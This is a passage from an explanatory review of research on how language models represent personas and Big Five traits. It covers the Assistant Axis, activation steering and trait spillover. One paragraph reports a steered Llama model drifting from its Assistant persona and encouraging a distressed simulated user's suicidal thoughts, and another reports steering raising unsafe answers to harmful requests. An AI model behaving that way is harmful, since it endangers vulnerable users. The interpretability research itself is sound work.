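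Names also bring other traits with them. Suppose that a network really has separate, perpendicular directions for honesty and warmth, $u_H$ and $u_W$, so that it could change either one alone. A researcher who wants to find the honesty direction picks some honest characters and some dishonest ones. The two groups differ by 8 points in honesty, but because honest characters tend to be warm, they also differ by 4 points in warmth. The researcher who looks for warmth has the same problem in reverse. The directions they extract are

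$$v_H=8u_H+4u_W,\qquad v_W=4u_H+8u_W$$

The usual measure of overlap between directions is their *cosine*, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is

$$\cos(v_H,v_W)=\frac{8\times4+4\times8}{8^2+4^2}=0.8$$

Two traits with completely separate controls can therefore show a large overlap. This is a concern here because the researchers chose, for each trait, the five characters volunteers had rated highest and the five they had rated lowest. The human ratings thus influenced the model's map, which makes the 0.775 partly circular. The 0.635 avoids this circularity, but a model told only to be cunning may produce a typical cunning person, complete with the other traits such people have, and the subtraction would then mix the traits in the same way.

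A network that stored only whole characters could also produce this map. Subtracting dishonest characters from honest ones gives an "honesty direction" even if nothing inside the network corresponds to honesty alone. So the agreement between the two maps doesn't show whether characters or traits are the causal unit, or even that the model uses the map when it writes. The researchers call their comparison structural rather than causal, and didn't test whether changing one of these directions changes the model's other traits.

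### A map of characters

*The Assistant Axis* starts from characters instead of traits. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive. In each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. Different characters should answer these questions differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. The researchers averaged the internal activity over each role's answers to get one point per role, then computed the principal components of the points.

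Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among roles. The first component was very similar in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and bohemians at the other. The second was similar only in Qwen and Llama, where it ran roughly from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers. Gemma's third component had little in common with those of the other two models.

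The researchers then located the default Assistant on this map. On the first component it was only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role, while on the next nine it was between 27% and 50% of the way in from the nearer end. They concluded that the first component measures how much a character resembles the Assistant. When they repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the largest component again separated traits expected of an assistant, such as "methodical" and "calm", from traits such as "flippant" and "bitter".

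This is evidence that models represent characters in an orderly way, with the Assistant as one character among others. It is also evidence against the idea that characters vary only from good to bad. If they did, one component would account for nearly all the variance, and the Assistant's position on the others would hardly matter. A tutor and an auditor may both be close to the Assistant on the first component and still differ a lot in warmth.

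The components depend on which roles are chosen. A list with ghosts, swarms and a leviathan will show a large difference between fantastical and office-bound characters, which a list of plumbers, nurses and accountants might not. The researchers also separated answers in which the model fully took on the role from those in which it still said it was an AI, and many roles contributed a point for each kind. The first component may therefore partly reflect whether the model says it is an AI, which is narrower than what kind of character it is.

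The map seems to exist before post-training, but the evidence is limited. Of the three models, only Gemma had a suitable base model. The researchers gave this base model the answers that the chat version had written, measured its internal activity as it processed them, and found components nearly identical to the chat version's. Since both versions processed the same text, some of the similarity must come from the text. The base model might arrange characters such as ghosts and consultants differently if it wrote their answers itself.

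A map of characters also looks the same whether the model selects characters or sets traits. Suppose the network has a separate direction $u_i$ for each of five traits, and portrays character $c$ by setting each trait to a level $t_i(c)$. Its average activity in that role is then

$$a(c)=a_0+\sum_{i=1}^{5}t_i(c)\,u_i$$

where $a_0$ is whatever all roles have in common. However many roles the researchers test, the points will vary in at most five dimensions. The result would be a tidy, low-dimensional map of characters, drawn from a network that contains only traits.

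Steering gives more direct evidence. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default Assistant's activity and the average over all roles, and pushed the models along it. A small push away from the Assistant made them more likely to take on a role completely, so a model told to be a lawyer stopped saying it was a language model. A larger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Pushing towards the Assistant made the models more helpful and less harmful. The axis also tracked changes during conversations. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama moved steadily away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity within a normal range on the axis reduced such behaviour.

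One direction can change a model's identity, style and harmfulness together, as we would expect if it changes which character the model portrays. But the researchers built this direction from everything that distinguishes the Assistant from 275 other roles, so it would have broad effects even if each of those differences could be controlled separately. A developer who wants to change only warmth needs to know what narrower directions do.

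### Steering one trait at a time

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, make the strongest claim for separate control. They extracted ten directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and call them "approximately orthogonal" (nearly perpendicular). They report that adding and subtracting these directions changes the model's personality predictably, and they call the traits causally independent.

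Many of the directions aren't close to perpendicular. The cosine is 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and 0.60 between "nervous" and "careless". Feng and colleagues plausibly attribute these overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable.

To see whether an overlap causes spillover, they steered the model towards nervousness and had a judge model score its answers for both nervousness and carelessness, from 0 to 100:

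| Strength of steering towards "nervous" | Nervousness | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

From no steering to the strongest steering, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, so the side effect was 18% of the main effect. At half that strength, it was 24%.

Steering towards "nervous" raises carelessness much less than the cosine between the two vectors would suggest. If the vectors are equally long and only their overlap matters, steering towards "nervous" at strength 2 should raise carelessness about as much as steering towards "careless" at strength 1.2. But steering towards "careless" at strength 1 raised the carelessness score to 83.8, while steering towards "nervous" at strength 2 raised it only to 18.2. Something in the rest of the nervous vector must limit the effect, or the network must respond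 differently to the two vectors.

The main evidence for causal independence comes from steering a trait that had little room to rise. Feng and colleagues kept the model at a fixed level of outgoingness and steered it from less to more compassionate. Its extraversion score rose by only 1.9 points, but its agreeableness score rose by only 13.1 because it started near the top of the scale. The side effect was therefore about 15% of the main effect, hardly less than for "nervous" and "careless", whose directions overlap a lot. "Outgoing" and "compassionate" may well be more independent than that pair, but this experiment can't show it. "Calm" and "dependable", the pair with the largest overlap, also have little room to rise, since both start above 93 out of 100. A better test of that pair would be to steer the model away from calmness, which lowers its calmness score to 55, and measure how much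 less dependable it becomes.

Feng and colleagues also found that the side effects of steering add up. Steering towards "inventive" alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points, and steering towards "nervous" alone raised it by 7.7. Steering towards both raised it by exactly the sum, 8.4 points, to a score of 11.2, as expected if the link between traits is fixed. But a choice of character fits the data almost as well. If the score is the percentage chance that the model plays a careless character, and steering towards each trait multiplies the odds of this, the expected score is about 13. Telling the two explanations apart would take stronger steering or traits with larger side effects.

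Steering also affected behaviour that none of the ten directions was meant to capture. Without steering, the model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of the prompts in a standard set of harmful requests. The figure rose to 29.8% when the researchers steered it towards "inventive" and 29.1% for "careless", and fell to 21.1% for "nervous". Steering towards "nervous" therefore made the model more careless but slightly safer. A single scale from good to bad can't easily explain this combination. It could reflect a familiar character, since nervous people make slips and also avoid trouble, or two separate links from nervousness to other traits. The differences are small, and steering in random directions at the same strength would show how much of them comes from simply disturbing the network.

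### Removing the overlap

Subtracting the shared part from one of two overlapping directions makes them geometrically independent. Removing the overlap with "dependable" from the "calm" direction would leave a vector with only two thirds of its original length, and control over calmness would weaken if the removed part produced much of the effect. The subtraction also might not stop the spillover, because later layers of the network can turn a change in one direction into a change in another. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim that geometric independence doesn't guarantee independent effects on behaviour.

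*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Big Five traits occupy a shared subspace with few dimensions. The researchers found this subspace by combining one direction per trait and keeping the components that covered over 95% of the variation between them. This doesn't settle whether the traits are separate, because any five directions fit into five dimensions, however independent they are. The finding would count against separate traits only if two or three dimensions were enough, and even then researchers would still need to measure how much steering one trait changes the others.

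In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier for each trait to tell high-trait from low-trait text by a model's internal activity, then used what it had learned as a steering direction. Applying several of these directions at successive layers made Llama-3-8B incoherent before its personality had changed much. They attribute this to training each classifier on ordinary activity, when the second direction is applied to activity that the first has already changed, producing patterns absent from the second classifier's training data.

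To fix this, they trained the directions in sequence. They trained the classifier for the second trait on a mixture of ordinary activity and activity that the first direction had already shifted, and did the same for later traits, each time including the shifts from earlier directions. They then aimed for a character with high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism, leaving the other two traits alone, and report that the model came close to this profile with little interference.

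This suggests that some failures to combine traits come from the steering method rather than from a link between the traits. Feng and colleagues did not see this collapse when they added their vectors together at a single layer, which also suggests this, although the models and steering strengths differed too.

Still, reaching a target doesn't show that each control changes only one trait. Hoppe and colleagues adjusted the strength of every direction to get as close to the profile as they could, and such adjustments can hide spillover. Suppose one control raises honesty by 1 and warmth by 0.5, and another raises honesty by 0.5 and warmth by 1. Setting the first to 4/3 and the second to −2/3 changes honesty by

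$$\tfrac{4}{3}(1)-\tfrac{2}{3}(0.5)=1$$

and warmth by

$$\tfrac{4}{3}(0.5)-\tfrac{2}{3}(1)=0$$

Each control also changes other traits, but using both together changes only honesty. A developer who needs to change traits independently may therefore not need a separate control for each one. However, the combined effect has to stay the same in other contexts, and side effects that cancel out when the model plays the Assistant may not cancel out when it plays a nurse.

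Character selection could also easily have produced the target profile. Loud, unkind and highly strung people are common in fiction, so the three directions might together have made one familiar character more likely. The evidence is also thin because each answer could be at most 20 tokens long, about one sentence, which gives a judge little text to assess. A harder test would use a combination of traits that seldom occurs in text, allow longer answers, and score several traits that nobody was trying to change.

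### When two traits meet

Most of these studies tested a few chosen combinations. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, including sarcasm, optimism, sycophancy and the Big Five. They steered the model towards both traits of a pair at the highest strength they used, and compared each trait's score with its score when they steered towards it alone. They sorted the traits into defaults, which the model already showed strongly without steering, and *steerable* traits, which it showed less until they steered it. The table gives the number of pairs with each outcome:

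| Pair | Both traits held up | One trait dominated | Both fell sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two defaults | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One default, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 |

In well over half of the pairs, at least one trait became much weaker when the other was present. This doesn't fit well with the idea that personality traits can be adjusted independently, at least at high strength.

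The 40 pairs in which both traits collapsed are the most interesting for character selection. If no familiar character has both traits, a model that selects characters may end up portraying neither. But the combined push may also have been too large. Two perpendicular pushes of equal size add up to one 41% larger than either, and a large enough push in any direction will damage a model's writing. Zeng and colleagues didn't test random directions, so their results can't rule this out. No pair with a default trait collapsed, perhaps because default traits hardly respond to steering even on their own.

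The human ratings of fictional characters show how often each pair of traits occurs in the same character, so researchers could check whether the pairs that collapsed are also the ones that rarely occur together. Character selection predicts that they are. If the size of the push causes the collapse, it should instead depend on the length of the combined vector, and a random vector of that length should do similar damage.

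Traits that held up together aren't necessarily separate either. If steering a model towards sarcasm also makes it rude, then steering it towards both will work very well, and the pair will count as a success even though the traits are linked. To detect this, researchers would have to steer towards each of the 19 traits alone and measure all 19 each time. The resulting table of side effects would be far more useful for our question than the list of compatible pairs.

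### Do combinations need directions of their own?

If traits are separate, the direction for a combination of traits should be roughly the sum of the directions for each trait. If the combination instead picks out a particular kind of person, its direction might also include other traits that such a person tends to have. For example, charm and dishonesty together might pick out a charming swindler, who is probably also patient, well dressed and good at remembering names.

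Zai and colleagues measured this by extracting directions for combinations directly. They had three small models play over 2,100 fictional characters and answer a questionnaire on eight "functions" from Jung's theory of personality, such as generating possibilities or checking logic. The theory has little scientific support, and they used it only as a set of labels. They found the direction for each function by comparing the internal activity for the ten characters who scored highest on it with the activity for the ten who scored lowest. For a combination, they ranked the characters by the sum of two scores instead.

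They then looked for the weights that best rebuild the joint direction $u_{12}$ from the two single ones:

$$u_{12}=w_1u_1+w_2u_2+r$$

The length of the leftover part $r$ is 0 if the joint direction is exactly a weighted sum of the single directions, and about 1 if the single directions don't help to rebuild it. Over twelve combinations, the length averaged 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. When joint directions were rebuilt from the wrong pairs of functions, the leftover was about twice as long, at 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38.

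A leftover of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the joint direction's squared length, because lengths at right angles combine by their squares. Part of it may be chance, since each direction depends on just twenty characters, and the joint direction uses a partly different twenty from the single ones. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, directions for the same trait had a median correlation of only 0.6 when they came from different pairs of characters, which gives some idea of how much the choice of characters can matter. Zai and colleagues could estimate this effect by extracting each joint direction twice, from two separate sets of characters. If the two versions differ from each other as much as either differs from the weighted sum, the choice of characters is enough to explain the leftover.

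Steering Llama with one joint direction changed both target scores. But the steered model was rating itself on a questionnaire, and the scoring gives items in favour of a function more weight (0.7) than items against it (0.3). A model that agreed one point more with every statement would therefore gain 10 points out of 100 on all eight functions. In the tests of single functions, no score rose more than 10.8 points above its starting level, so a stronger tendency to agree could account for much of the increases. The decreases, of up to about 45 points, are too large to be explained by a small shift in that tendency.

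Zai and colleagues didn't test whether the weighted sum changes behaviour in the same way as the joint direction. To find out, researchers could steer one copy of a model with each, at strengths that change the two target traits by the same amount in both copies, and have people rate both copies' writing on many other traits. If raters can't tell the copies apart, the combination needs no direction of its own. If the joint direction also makes the model more patient or more vain, in ways that suit a familiar kind of person, the part of it missing from the weighted sum represents something about the character beyond the two traits. Repeating the comparison while the model plays a judge, a nurse and a swindler would show whether those extra changes are a fixed side effect of the direction or depend on the character the model is already playing.
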